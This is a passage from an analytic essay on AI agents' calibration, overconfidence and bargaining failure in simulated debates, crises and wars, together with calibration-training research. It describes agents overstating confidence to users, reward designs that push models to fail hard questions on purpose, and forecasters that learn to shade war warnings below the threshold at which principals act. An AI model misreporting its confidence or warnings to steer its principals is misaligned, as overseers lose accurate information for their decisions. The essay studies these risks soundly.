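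Whether calibration removes most of the impasses therefore depends on what the two sides still hide from each other. If their private information resembled that of the dice players, about 17 of the 60 disputes would have no acceptable division. If one side knew nearly everything, the number could approach 48. Debates are a favorable case for calibration training because debaters see almost everything their opponents see, which would not be true of two military agents.

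### Whether a bet is a belief

All these calculations treat a bet as the model's honest estimate of its probability of winning, but the experiment's betting rules did not encourage honesty. Each debater started with 100 tokens, and the winner kept its own bet and received its opponent's.

These rules are ambiguous about what the winner receives. If a winner's profit includes an amount equal to its own bet, a model should bet everything whenever its chance of winning exceeds 50%. If the winner gets back only its own bet and its opponent's, a larger bet increases the possible loss but not the possible gain, so the best bet is zero. Under a proper scoring rule, a model would have done best by reporting the probability it believed.

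Some models did treat the bet as a stake. One reasoned that its copy would certainly bet high, so it should bet the maximum to collect the largest payout. Another called its debate very close but bet above 50 to show how confident it was.

Such cases seem to have been uncommon. Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each bet with the private reasoning behind it. In debates between different models, it classified 94.4% of the bets as matching the reasoning and only 3.1% as too high. But the reasoning included a number in just 39.3% of cases, so Gemini usually had to infer a probability from words. Even a perfect match would show only that a model's bet was consistent with its reasoning, and the model might have given a different number under a rule that rewarded accuracy.

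The public debates are especially hard to interpret because the paper describes them in two ways. According to the main text, the models were told only that they faced an equal. If so, making the bets public hardly changed them, since the average opening bet was 63.5%, compared with 64.1% in private. But the prompt printed in the appendix also states that the model's chance is exactly 50%. If the models saw that prompt, the right comparison is with the private debates that included the same statement, where the average was 50.0%, and the extra 13.5 points in public could be bluffing.

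*The Confidence Game* (2026) separates belief from bluffing more clearly. In its experiments, an AI agent learns its true probability of being correct on each task and chooses how confident to appear to a user, who decides whether to delegate the task. In settings where theory predicts that an agent with a low probability will always overstate its confidence, the agent did so about 72% of the time. Its stated confidence was miscalibrated even though it knew the true probability. In a crisis, an agent could similarly overstate its strength for the reasons Fearon gives while privately holding a calibrated forecast.

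The debaters' confidence also varied with the set-up in ways that are hard to explain. Prasad and Nguyen ran another 28 debates with a fourth round, using five of the ten models. The average bet again rose during the debates, but it started at only 49.7% and ended at 58.6%. Prasad and Nguyen attribute the low start to the choice of models, but in the main debates between different models, the same five opened at 72.7% on average, almost exactly the figure for all ten.

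### Newer models and other tasks

The debates took place between February and May 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones that debated. Research from 2026 also finds overconfidence, but about different things.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it worked. Agents using GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average, but only 35% of the solutions worked. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%. Before any work began, Gemini's estimates averaged 99%.

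These tasks had no opponent. An agent that overrates everyone's work equally might be badly wrong about whether its solution is correct and still be right about whose solution is better. Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the models favored their own work. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than another model's, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own, which was partly justified because GPT solved more tasks. If GPT and Gemini competed, only GPT's bias would make them jointly overoptimistic.

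Confidence also tended to fall during these tasks, whereas it rose in the debates. When asked for estimates during the work, GPT became less confident on 71% of the tasks and Claude on 97%. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, ten percentage points below its actual success rate. These declines were of little use in predicting failure. GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount whether the task succeeded or failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on the tasks that succeeded. A model can therefore be overconfident at one stage of a task and underconfident at another.

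A simple statistical adjustment corrected some of the overconfidence, reducing the average gap between GPT's stated probabilities and its success rates from 0.42 to 0.01. This supports the view that calibration would remove a large, avoidable error. But the adjustment cannot make the forecasts better at distinguishing working solutions from failed ones. Given one of each, picked at random, GPT's reviewers gave the working solution a higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the adjusted estimates would therefore be fairly close to GPT's overall success rate of 35%.

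In a contest, that lack of resolution would help prevent conflict, because calibrated agents with little resolution have little room to disagree. Calibration might therefore remove more disagreement between today's agents than between more capable agents that withhold information from each other.

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) studies overconfidence about what an opponent is hiding. In a game with concealed pieces, a language model made 62 captures in which it was at least 50% confident that it knew the piece's identity, and it was right once. The result held up in a planned repetition; the model was right in none of the first 22 captures and one of the next 40. Across captures generally, its Brier score was about seven times worse than if it had treated all the opponent's remaining pieces as equally likely. This comparison does not account for the possibility that some pieces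 may be more likely than others to be exposed to capture.

These errors concern hidden pieces rather than the chance of winning the game, but they show why an agent's overall record can mislead. An agent tends to act when its confidence is high, so the cases in which it acts may be the ones where it is most wrong. An agent that is only slightly overconfident on average could be much more overconfident in the disputes where it chooses to attack.

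### Predicting an opponent in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studies a setting closer to war. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides predicted what the other would do, then chose their actions simultaneously. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but showed the models only verbal descriptions of the actions.

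| Model | Average error | Average underestimate (+) or overestimate (−) of aggression | Predictions within 50 points | Underestimates of 200 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

The average errors are hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are uneven. Only 80 points separate a return to pre-crisis positions from a full-scale conventional assault, while 100 points separate a nuclear threat from a limited nuclear strike. The large underestimates are more worrying than the averages. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to victory and expected GPT-5.2 to stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which is 600 points higher on the scale, and won.

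Gemini twice predicted a milder move just before GPT-5.2's action turned into all-out nuclear war. In both games, a random accident built into the simulation pushed the action beyond what GPT-5.2 had chosen, which explains part of Gemini's error. But even the action GPT-5.2 chose was more extreme than Gemini had predicted.

Payne measures forecasts of an opponent's next move, not forecasts of who will win. The models stated how confident they were in each prediction, but the errors in the table don't show whether that confidence was calibrated. The closest parallel in the bargaining model is S's judgment about whether D will accept a low offer. A side that underestimates its opponent's willingness to escalate will make too many low offers.

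Yet optimism did not consistently make the models aggressive. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents the most, but in games without deadlines it usually responded with restraint, and it lost all four of those games against the other models. Gemini expected too much aggression from its opponents, which Payne suggests may explain why it reacted so aggressively. More accurate forecasts might have made GPT-5.2 fight harder and Gemini calmer.

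### How people compare

If human leaders are just as overconfident, replacing their judgment with an AI system's may not increase the danger. Prasad and Nguyen compare their results with a 2007 study by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep, in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. Two opponents who each gave that estimate would total 130%, compared with 146% for the opening bets of different models and 128% for the opening bets of copies of the same model.

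The human estimates varied far more than the opening bets of different models, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8. Prasad and Nguyen take this as a sign that people adjust their confidence to the circumstances. They may be right, but careless guesses could also produce a wide spread, and the only way to tell would be to compare the estimates with the results of the debates.

College debaters are also a poor stand-in for the officials who advise on war. A government deciding whether to rely on an AI adviser would need to know how well calibrated those officials are about military and political events. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But the study compared choices, and a model may choose force because it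 overestimates its chances of winning, gives less weight to losses, or wrongly predicts how its opponent will respond. Good calibration about winning would address only the first of these causes.

### Conflict with no odds to misjudge

People who claim that miscalibration is the larger danger usually compare it with disagreement between calibrated agents. AI agents may also fight when there is no probability of winning for them to estimate. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. Each agent did best if it attacked while the other did nothing, and worst if it did nothing while the other attacked. Both did better if neither attacked than if both did.

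In the basic version, 65% of the games ended in conflict, usually in the first round. Letting the agents exchange public messages reduced this to 42.5%, and telling them the game had exactly ten rounds raised it to 100%. In their private reasoning, some agents said they attacked first as a precaution. These agents resemble the countries in Fey and Ramsay's last example, which attack because they expect to be attacked, and a better forecast of who would win would not have changed the agents' choice.

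## What calibration training would and would not change

If much of the danger comes from miscalibration, developers might be able to remove it through training. Since 2025 they have had some success, but mostly with models that judge their own answers to questions, where a program can check every answer. Disputes between AI agents would be much worse training material, because the most dangerous opponents are rare and nobody learns who would have won when a dispute is settled.

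### Rewards for correct answers and honest confidence

Reasoning models learn largely through *reinforcement learning*. The model works through a problem and answers it, a program checks the answer, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that earned a high reward more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a confident correct answer, and an admission of ignorance the same reward as an error. The model therefore does best by always guessing. If the model also states its confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward, so the reward doesn't encourage honesty about it.

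The same would happen if developers rewarded an agent only for correctly naming the winner of a contest. It would name itself whether it put its chance of winning at 55% or 95%, and the probability it attached to the claim would not affect its reward.

Some rewards that do depend on the stated probability are worse. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, an agent that puts its chance at 60% expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% but only 0.40 for saying 100%, so it should claim to be certain. Squaring the difference, as the Brier score does, removes this incentive.

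Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from the reward for correctness. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct and it states a confidence of q, its expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only if the model states the true probability that its answer is correct, and p² is largest when it gives the answer most likely to be correct. The model therefore can't increase its expected reward by giving up accuracy for better calibration. Damani and colleagues prove a similar result for other proper scoring rules, as long as the penalties are bounded.

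The balance between the two parts of the reward, correctness and the Brier score, matters. With the Brier score alone, an honest model with probability p of success expects a reward of −p(1 − p), which is highest, at zero, when either success or failure is certain. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and it got only 0.03% of easy math problems right, compared with 95.4% when the same model was rewarded for correctness alone.

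Doubling the weight of the Brier score rewards the model for deliberately failing hard questions and reporting zero confidence, because the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On questions with some of the evidence removed, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy ones and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard ones. Accuracy hardly changed on one math dataset but fell almost to zero on another.

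An agent that fights the contests it forecasts would have the same incentive. If its reward depended only on the accuracy of its forecasts, it could earn a perfect score by forecasting a 0% chance of winning and then surrendering.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting a model's forecasts into ten bands by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band, is the *expected calibration error*, and a perfect score is zero.

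Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained Qwen3-8B, a newer small model, on math problems. They also tested their own reward, for which the model states a second confidence level during its reasoning. If the answer is right, the model loses reward for any gap between the two confidence levels. If the answer is wrong, it loses more reward the higher the confidence it stated during its reasoning.

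| Experiment | Reward | Accuracy, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Lee and Lee | Before training | 55.6% | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.34 |
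| | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| | Correctness and Brier score | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| | The same, plus confidence in reasoning | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

Training for correctness alone made both models worse calibrated on unfamiliar tasks than they were before training. Adding the Brier score cut this calibration error by more than half, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the loss was larger in Lee and Lee's tests of a third model, based on Llama, where the Brier score reduced accuracy on familiar tasks from 59.5% to 52.1%. Their own reward recovered about 60% of that loss.

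The errors that remain on unfamiliar tasks are large enough to matter in a dispute. If two agents each overestimated their chances of winning by an average of 21 percentage points, their estimates would add up to an average of 142%. If each side would lose 10% of the value in dispute by fighting, no deal is possible when the estimates add up to more than 120%.

Developers can influence the direction of these errors. Tan and colleagues compared eight rewards, one of which depended only on correctness, not on stated confidence. A model that learned perfectly would be calibrated under the other seven, which differed in how heavily they penalized overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Models generally became less overconfident as the relative penalty for overconfidence increased. The reward that penalized overconfidence most heavily had little effect on accuracy in three of the four datasets,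 but on the easier questions of an advanced math dataset, accuracy was 33%, compared with 53% under the correctness-only reward.

A reward that favors caution could help prevent wars, because two agents that both underestimate their chances can always find an acceptable division. But an agent that estimates its chance at 40% when it is really 50% will accept 0.3 of the good instead of holding out for 0.4. A government would therefore have little reason to train its own agent this way unless it could verify that its rival had done the same.

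Training with the Brier score also makes forecasts more informative. When one right and one wrong answer to unfamiliar questions were picked at random, the model that Damani and colleagues trained with the Brier score was more confident in the right one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained only for correctness. This is an advantage for most purposes, but calibrated agents can be jointly overoptimistic only if their forecasts have some resolution. Training could therefore remove disagreement caused by overconfidence and add some caused by private information.

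### One model on both sides

A single model can be overoptimistic about conflicting answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues asked their models the same questions several times and, for each question, added up a model's average confidence in each different answer. Only one answer could be right, so the total should not have exceeded 100%. The model trained with the Brier score had totals close to 100% on familiar questions but higher on unfamiliar ones. The model trained only for correctness had even higher totals. No private information was involved, since the question was the same each time.

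*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a model to list several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. If only one answer can be right, the reward also requires the confidences to add up to no more than 100%. In the paper's sample diagnosis, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

A military adviser trained this way would give consistent probabilities of victory for its own side and for the enemy. But if two governments each consult their own copy, the copies answer separately, and each could give its own side an 80% chance of winning. The reward in these experiments depends on the model's own answers and on the truth, so a model isn't rewarded for agreeing with a copy that advises the other side.

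### A good record against weaker opponents

Suppose an agent gave itself a 90% chance of winning before each of 1,000 contests and won 900, so its overall record is perfectly calibrated. It won ten of its 20 contests against its only equal and 890 of the other 980, or 90.8%. If its equal has a similar record, both agents gave themselves a 90% chance in all 20 of the contests between them. Their estimates added up to 180%, and with fighting costs of 0.1 for each side, no division was ever acceptable to both.

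The 11.1% cap on how often two calibrated agents can both claim at least a 90% chance of winning applies across a whole population of contests, so it doesn't limit how often this happens in the meetings of one pair.

A developer who looked at the 20 contests separately would find the error, because an agent with a true 90% chance of winning each contest would win ten or fewer in less than one in 100,000 such sets of 20. The agent could also have avoided the error, since it presumably knew whom it was fighting. In principle, a proper scoring rule rewards it for using this knowledge. But if it said 50% against its equal and 90.8% against everyone else, its average Brier score would improve only from 0.090 to 0.087. Training might easily fail to produce such a small gain, even though the 20 contests could be the only ones that threaten a major war.

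Developers of military agents are likely to face this problem. Few states are close to equal in power, and at any time few AI systems are close to the best, so an agent would practice mostly against weaker systems or its own earlier versions. Training it against exact copies of itself would help, because it would then be calibrated only if the two sides' average forecasts added up to 100%. But a rival's agent is not an exact copy, and the developers may be unable to obtain it for training.

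Two agents can also be calibrated on entirely different kinds of conflict, such as naval battles for one and cyberattacks for the other. If they meet in a war that involves both, each may estimate that it has a 90% chance of winning. Results about agents calibrated on the same population of conflicts do not limit how often this can happen.

Results from math tests suggest how much calibration error can depend on the population of problems. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems with the Brier score and found a calibration error of 0.10 on three sets of problems. Lee and Lee trained the same model with the same reward and source of problems, but found an error of 0.22 on those three sets plus three from mathematics competitions. Differences in how the two teams ran the training may also explain part of the gap.

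### Learning only from fights

Every answer in these experiments produced a reward. But agents in a dispute find out who would win only by fighting, and their own forecasts help determine whether they fight.

The dice contest shows how calibration training can go wrong. At first, each side forecasts its true chance of winning given its own number, and with costs of 0.1 the two sides fight in ten of the 36 possible contests. Suppose that after many contests each side retrains only on its latest fights. It replaces its forecast for each number with the share of fights it won with that number, and keeps its old forecast for any number with which it had no fights.

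| Stage | Forecast with a 6 | With a 5 | With a 4 | With a 3 | Contests fought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 91.7% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 41.7% | 10 of 36 |
| After one retraining | 87.5% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 3 of 36 |
| After two | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 of 36 |
| After three | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 36 |

A side with a 4 at first fights only opponents with a 5 or a 6, so it loses every time and learns to forecast 0%. The same then happens to a side with a 5. After three rounds of retraining, the sides no longer fight. Fey and Ramsay derive this peaceful outcome from rational inference, but here the sides reach it by learning something false. A side with a 4 would win 58.3% of the time if it fought every opponent. Because it now forecasts 0%, it would give up almost the whole good to an opponent with a 1. It cannot discover the mistake because there are no more fights to learn from.

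Developers can avoid this selection by having agents fight simulated wars to the end. The agents then learn the result of every contest, including those they would otherwise have settled. But they become calibrated for the simulator, and a real war may differ from their training as much as competition problems differ from the easier math a model was trained on.

There are also too few real wars to reveal most errors. An agent that forecasts an 80% chance of winning each of ten wars, when its true chance is only 60%, will win seven or more 38% of the time. It would take more than 50 wars with the same forecast to distinguish with 95% reliability between this agent and a calibrated one.

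Commenters in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, disagree about how serious the shortage of data is. One doubts that there will be enough forecasting questions to train on, and worries that skill at forecasting may not make a model well calibrated about its own work. Another says that any agent intelligent enough to be frightening would notice its overconfidence after a few experiences and correct it. That may be true of overconfidence that shows up across many tasks. It is less convincing for overconfidence that appears only against equal opponents or only in major wars, because the first such experience could be the disaster that training was supposed to prevent.

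### What lawsuits show about selection

Lawyers also have to learn from an unrepresentative set of conflicts. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein published what became the standard account of which lawsuits reach trial. In their account, each side estimates what the court will decide. If the evidence clearly favors one side, their estimates are usually close and the parties settle to save legal costs. Trials therefore come mostly from close cases, where small errors can leave both parties optimistic. Priest and Klein predicted that if the parties have equal amounts at stake, plaintiffs will win about half of trials, whatever share they would win if every dispute were tried.

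Suppose plaintiffs have an overwhelming case in 90 disputes out of 100 and an even chance in the other ten. If only the ten close disputes go to trial, plaintiffs win five. An AI system trained only on verdicts might conclude that plaintiffs have an even chance in general, even though they would have won 95 of the 100 disputes if all of them had gone to trial.

In practice, plaintiffs' success rates at trial have often been far from half. Priest and Klein themselves explained that the parties may have unequal amounts at stake. Private information could also explain the difference. In the earlier bargaining example, only strong D's fought, so S won 20% of its wars, but it would have won 48% if it had fought all its opponents. No standard correction would therefore turn a record of fights into a forecast for all disputes. Developers would need to know why the other disputes were settled.

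Wars are harder to learn from than trials. Courts publish thousands of decisions under shared rules, and lawyers can study cases they did not work on. Wars are rare, and new weapons and alliances can make past wars a poor guide to the next one. A government that loses a war also may not survive to revise its next forecast.

The source of disagreement may also differ. In Priest and Klein's account, both parties estimate the strength of the same case with some error. The dice players make no such errors and disagree only because neither sees the other's die.

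### Forecasts of war as warnings

An agent can know its chances of winning a war without knowing whether the war will happen. In the original dice contest, a side with a 6 has a 91.7% chance of winning if every contest leads to a fight. Its own contest has a 66.7% chance of leading to a fight, and if it does, the side has an 87.5% chance of winning. A side with a 4 has a 58.3% chance of winning if every contest leads to a fight, but its own contest has a 33.3% chance of leading to one, and if it does, the side has no chance of winning. An agent trained to forecast only the first of these three probabilities might never warn its government about the other two.

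In March 2021 Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a post about catastrophes that arise from interactions among many AI systems. In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that even if failed bargaining between AI systems led to mutual destruction, this should not be much of a surprise on average, because the systems should be giving calibrated forecasts of it to their *principals*, the people or governments they act for. The participant also expected an AI system powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction to be reasonably good at forecasting this risk.

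An agent trained to forecast whether war will break out gets feedback from every dispute, including those that end in a settlement. In 36,000 dice contests, it would get this feedback 36,000 times, but it would learn who won a war only 10,000 times.

However, a calibrated forecast can still be of little use. An agent that forecasts a 28% chance of war before every dice contest is calibrated, since ten contests in 36 lead to war, but it never distinguishes those ten from the rest. Similarly, in the bargaining example, S knows that 30% of its low offers will lead to war but not which ones.

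The warning may not change S's decision either, because S already took the risk of war into account when it judged the low offer to be worth more. But a warning helps if the principals would suffer more from a war than the agent assumed. At a 30% risk, they should overrule the agent and make the generous offer if they expect their losses from war to exceed 83% of the value of the good. The losses from a nuclear war over a shipping strait would be far greater than that, so an honest 30% warning could prevent one. This is the strongest reason to want such forecasts, but it applies only if people see the warning before the agent makes the offer.

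Successful warnings also create a problem for training. Suppose the principals always settle when an agent puts the risk of war at 60% or more, and ignore lower forecasts. The agent believes the risk is 70% if they do nothing. If it says 70%, they settle, no war occurs, and it receives a Brier score of 0.49. If it says 59%, they do nothing, and it expects a score of 0.22, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors. Reinforcement learning could therefore teach the agent to keep its warnings just below the level at which people act. Oakes's miscalibrated forecaster faced a similar difficulty, because the outcome depended on the forecast.

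Developers could instead ask the agent for the risk of war under each offer, and score only the forecast for the offer that the principals choose. This removes the penalty for a warning that leads them to choose a safer offer. But an agent that cares only about its score might still distort its forecasts to steer the principals towards the offer whose result it can predict best. And if the principals always avoid the offers that the agent calls dangerous, they never learn whether those warnings were right.

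AI systems are already fairly good at forecasting public events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026 they were approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast of users of the forecasting site Metaculus. The post extrapolates that with specialized software the best systems would score about 31 by July, compared with 36 for top professional forecasters. These scores cover questions about many public events, so they don't show how well an AI system can predict a war in which it will choose the offers itself and an opponent is trying to mislead it.

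Another participant in the discussion of Critch's post was less confident that governments would delegate only to competent forecasters. Leaders might see that a system outperforms people in many fields and wrongly assume that it is equally good at predicting war, and competition might push them to deploy it before anyone had checked. Once fighting had begun, they might choose not to take back control even if they could, because they thought the system would fight the war better than they would or feared that intervening would put them at a decisive disadvantage. In that case, a calibrated warning would have to reach them before they delegated the decision, when the system might know little about the dispute that would lead to war.

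## The argument for forecasts calibrated to the other side's forecasts

Developers could train agents for conversation calibration instead of ordinary calibration. An agent meets this standard if its forecasts match outcomes within each group of contests where the other side has just stated the same forecast. If two such agents keep exchanging forecasts, they will come close to agreement in most contests.

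At the strait, each agent gives itself an 80% chance. If agent 1 is conversation-calibrated and still says 80% after hearing agent 2 say the same, it wins 80% of the contests in which this happens. Agent 2 wins only 20% of them, so it cannot stay calibrated if it keeps answering 80%. The same idea applies to an opponent's actions. An agent whose forecasts were calibrated separately for cases in which the opponent chose to fight would avoid the mistake that cursed players make.

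### How exchanging forecasts produces agreement

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) defines conversation calibration for pairs such as a doctor and a diagnostic model, where each has information about a patient that the other lacks. The model forecasts an event, the doctor replies with a forecast of the same event, and they take turns, without having to share evidence, until two successive forecasts differ by less than a chosen tolerance, ε. Both then receive the outcome and move on to the next case.

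In a contest, both sides would forecast whether side 1 will win. Suppose side 1 has rolled a 6 in the dice contest and gives itself a 91.7% chance. Only a 6 produces that forecast, so side 2 now knows both rolls. It replies 100% if it rolled a lower number and 50% if it also rolled a 6. Side 1 then repeats side 2's forecast, and they agree after three messages.

Conversation calibration requires much less than this perfect reasoning. Side 1 must win a share v of the contests in which side 2 said v just after side 1 said v′, for every v and v′. The same must hold for side 1's replies to side 2. Neither side needs a prior or has to take earlier messages into account.

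This condition leads to agreement because each reply that leaves the sides in disagreement is more accurate than the forecast it answers. Suppose side 1 puts its own chance of winning at 80%, and side 2 replies that side 1's chance is 40%. If side 2 is conversation-calibrated, side 1 wins 40% of such contests. Side 2's forecast then has an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.24 in these contests, compared with 0.40 for side 1's. The difference, 0.16, is the square of the gap between the two forecasts.

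A reply that differs from the previous forecast by at least ε therefore lowers the squared error by at least ε². If more than a share δ of all contests remain unresolved after a round of replies, that round has lowered the average error across all contests by at least ε²δ. The average error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0, so this can happen at most

1/(ε²δ)

times. With ε and δ both equal to 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, each consisting of one message. By then, the two forecasts will have come within 10 percentage points of each other in at least 90% of contests.

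Real conversations could be much shorter. A calibrated first forecast has an average squared error of at most 0.25, which already reduces the limit to about 250 messages. In the dice contest, side 2's first reply reduces the error from 0.169 to 0.042, the lowest possible.

### How much agreement peace requires, and what it costs to learn

An acceptable division exists if the gap between the two forecasts is no larger than the combined costs of fighting, so the forecasts must be closer when those costs are lower. The table shows what the theorem guarantees for 90% of contests. Its last column gives the approximate number of practice contests, leaving out constant factors, after which a training method described by Collina and colleagues is certain to work.

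| Cost of fighting to each side | Largest safe gap between forecasts | Limit on messages | Practice contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 points | 250 | 16 million |
| 0.05 | 10 points | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.01 | 2 points | 25,000 | 16 trillion |

After this much practice, the agents are still only approximately conversation-calibrated, which doubles the limit on messages.

The method works with any forecasting model, which makes its first forecast as usual. For each later round, and for each narrow band of forecasts the other side might have stated, a separate routine learns from the outcomes of past contests in that band. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the contests, which helps explain the enormous numbers. A model that could apply lessons from one band to another might learn much faster. But both sides must hear each other's latest forecast and learn the result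 of every contest. In real disputes they rarely find out who would have won, so most of the practice would have to be simulated. The guarantee also leaves out 10% of disputes, which could include the most dangerous ones.

Collina and colleagues also study parties who tell each other only which action they prefer. The parties agree when each considers the other's choice at most ε worse than its own, on a scale of benefit from 0 to 1. Each unresolved disagreement improves the average choice by ε instead of ε², so the limit falls to about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 when ε and δ are both 0.1. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 1,000, because ε now measures lost benefit instead of a gap between probabilities. The result requires both parties to judge actions by the same goals. It could help two advisers to one government decide whether to accept an offer, but it doesn't apply to two rivals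 dividing a strait, because they want opposite things.

Rivals could exchange forecasts through a mediator. In an extension to several parties, each rival's forecasts need to be calibrated only to the mediator's, and the mediator's forecasts to each rival's. With two rivals and a mediator, the limit is 6,000 messages for the same values of ε and δ.

These guarantees cover long series of contests, but a government cares most about the dispute it is in. Collina and colleagues extend the result to a single contest between two Bayesians who share a correct prior. Such agents automatically become conversation-calibrated over a long series. If every contest is an independent draw from the prior, the current one is as likely as any other to be resolved quickly. With 90% probability, a single contest is resolved within 3/(ε²δ) messages, or 3,000. Apart from the constant factor, this limit matches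 one that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved in 2005. Two agents trained without a shared prior have no such guarantee about any one dispute.

### Agreement without shared knowledge

Two sides can agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose side 1 secretly chooses to land in the north or the south, side 2 secretly chooses which of the two to defend, and side 1 wins if it lands where there are no defenders. If both choose at random, each gives itself a 50% chance of winning, so their forecasts agree immediately, even though they would know who will win if they shared their choices.

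*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses an abstract version of this example and proposes a stricter condition. Each side's forecasts must also be at least as accurate as those of any rule, from a chosen class, that it could have applied to its own evidence. If this holds separately for each pair of successive forecasts, the two sides can eventually be as accurate as the best rule in a class that uses both sides' evidence. But this works only if, whenever the combined evidence is useful, at least one side's own evidence is slightly useful too. The landing example doesn't meet this requirement, though agreeing on 50% may still be enough to prevent war.

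Agreement may also be temporary. According to *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), agents can quickly agree on the best action and then disagree again if they keep talking. In the worst case, lasting agreement takes so many messages that having one agent reveal its evidence outright would be far quicker.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows why agents should exchange probabilities as well as preferred actions. In one example, two agents hold three clues between them. The first clue shifts the probability by 20 points, and later clues shift it by 15 and 10 points, in directions that depend on the earlier ones. If the agents name only their preferred actions, they keep repeating the action the first clue suggests, which is not the best choice in a quarter of cases. If they exchange exact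 probabilities, each message adds a clue.

They also tested language models that saw different views of the same maze and had to choose an action together. Asking the models to state probabilities often worked no better than asking them to name an action, but performance consistently improved when the researchers used past outcomes to correct the stated probabilities. Because these agents shared a goal, the experiment provides little evidence about rivals, but it suggests that conversation calibration is useful in practice when agents want to cooperate.

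### Using disagreements to correct two models

Some disagreements between models come from differences in training rather than from private information. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes how to use such disagreements to find and correct errors.

Suppose two governments' models forecast 1,000 simulated naval battles. In 200 of them, model A gives side 1 a much better chance than model B does, 80% on average, compared with 40%. Side 1 wins 90 of these battles, or 45%. Model A's forecasts were 35 points too high on average, so the procedure lowers them by 35 points in all 200. This reduces model A's average squared error in those battles by 0.35², or about 0.12. The governments then look for another group of disagreements and repeat the process.

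Suppose the models' forecasts differ by more than ε in a share α of cases. These cases fall into two groups, according to which model gives the higher forecast. In each group, the models' average forecasts differ by more than ε, so at least one average must differ from the actual win rate by ε/2 or more. The larger group contains at least half of these cases, so correcting the error there lowers that model's squared error across all cases by at least αε²/8. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually end, and they end only when the models nearly agree on almost every case. The models may still both be wrong. Two models that forecast 50% before every battle agree completely, even if a better model could have predicted each result.

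The procedure needs shared data because both governments must accept the same outcomes, or at least agree on how to generate them. Otherwise, model A's owner could dismiss the 45% as the product of a biased simulator. The models must also forecast the same cases from the same descriptions. At the strait, side 1 cannot run its model on side 2's secret plans. It could find disagreements by comparing the two models' forecasts, but its corrected forecast would then depend on the forecast side 2 reports from its model, which might be a lie.

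Governments could still reconcile their models on public simulations before a crisis. Any disagreement between the models in a later dispute would then be more likely to come from secret information than from differences in training. For the few cases where models continue to disagree, Roth and colleagues suggest giving the decision more time and human expertise.

### What a weak side gains by lying

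In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina and colleagues assume that both parties act in good faith, but rivals have reasons not to. In the earlier bargaining example, a weak opponent gets 0.7 instead of 0.3 if S believes it is strong. Suppose each of the 300 strong and 700 weak opponents states its chance of winning before S makes an offer. An honest strong opponent says 80%, and an honest weak one says 40%.

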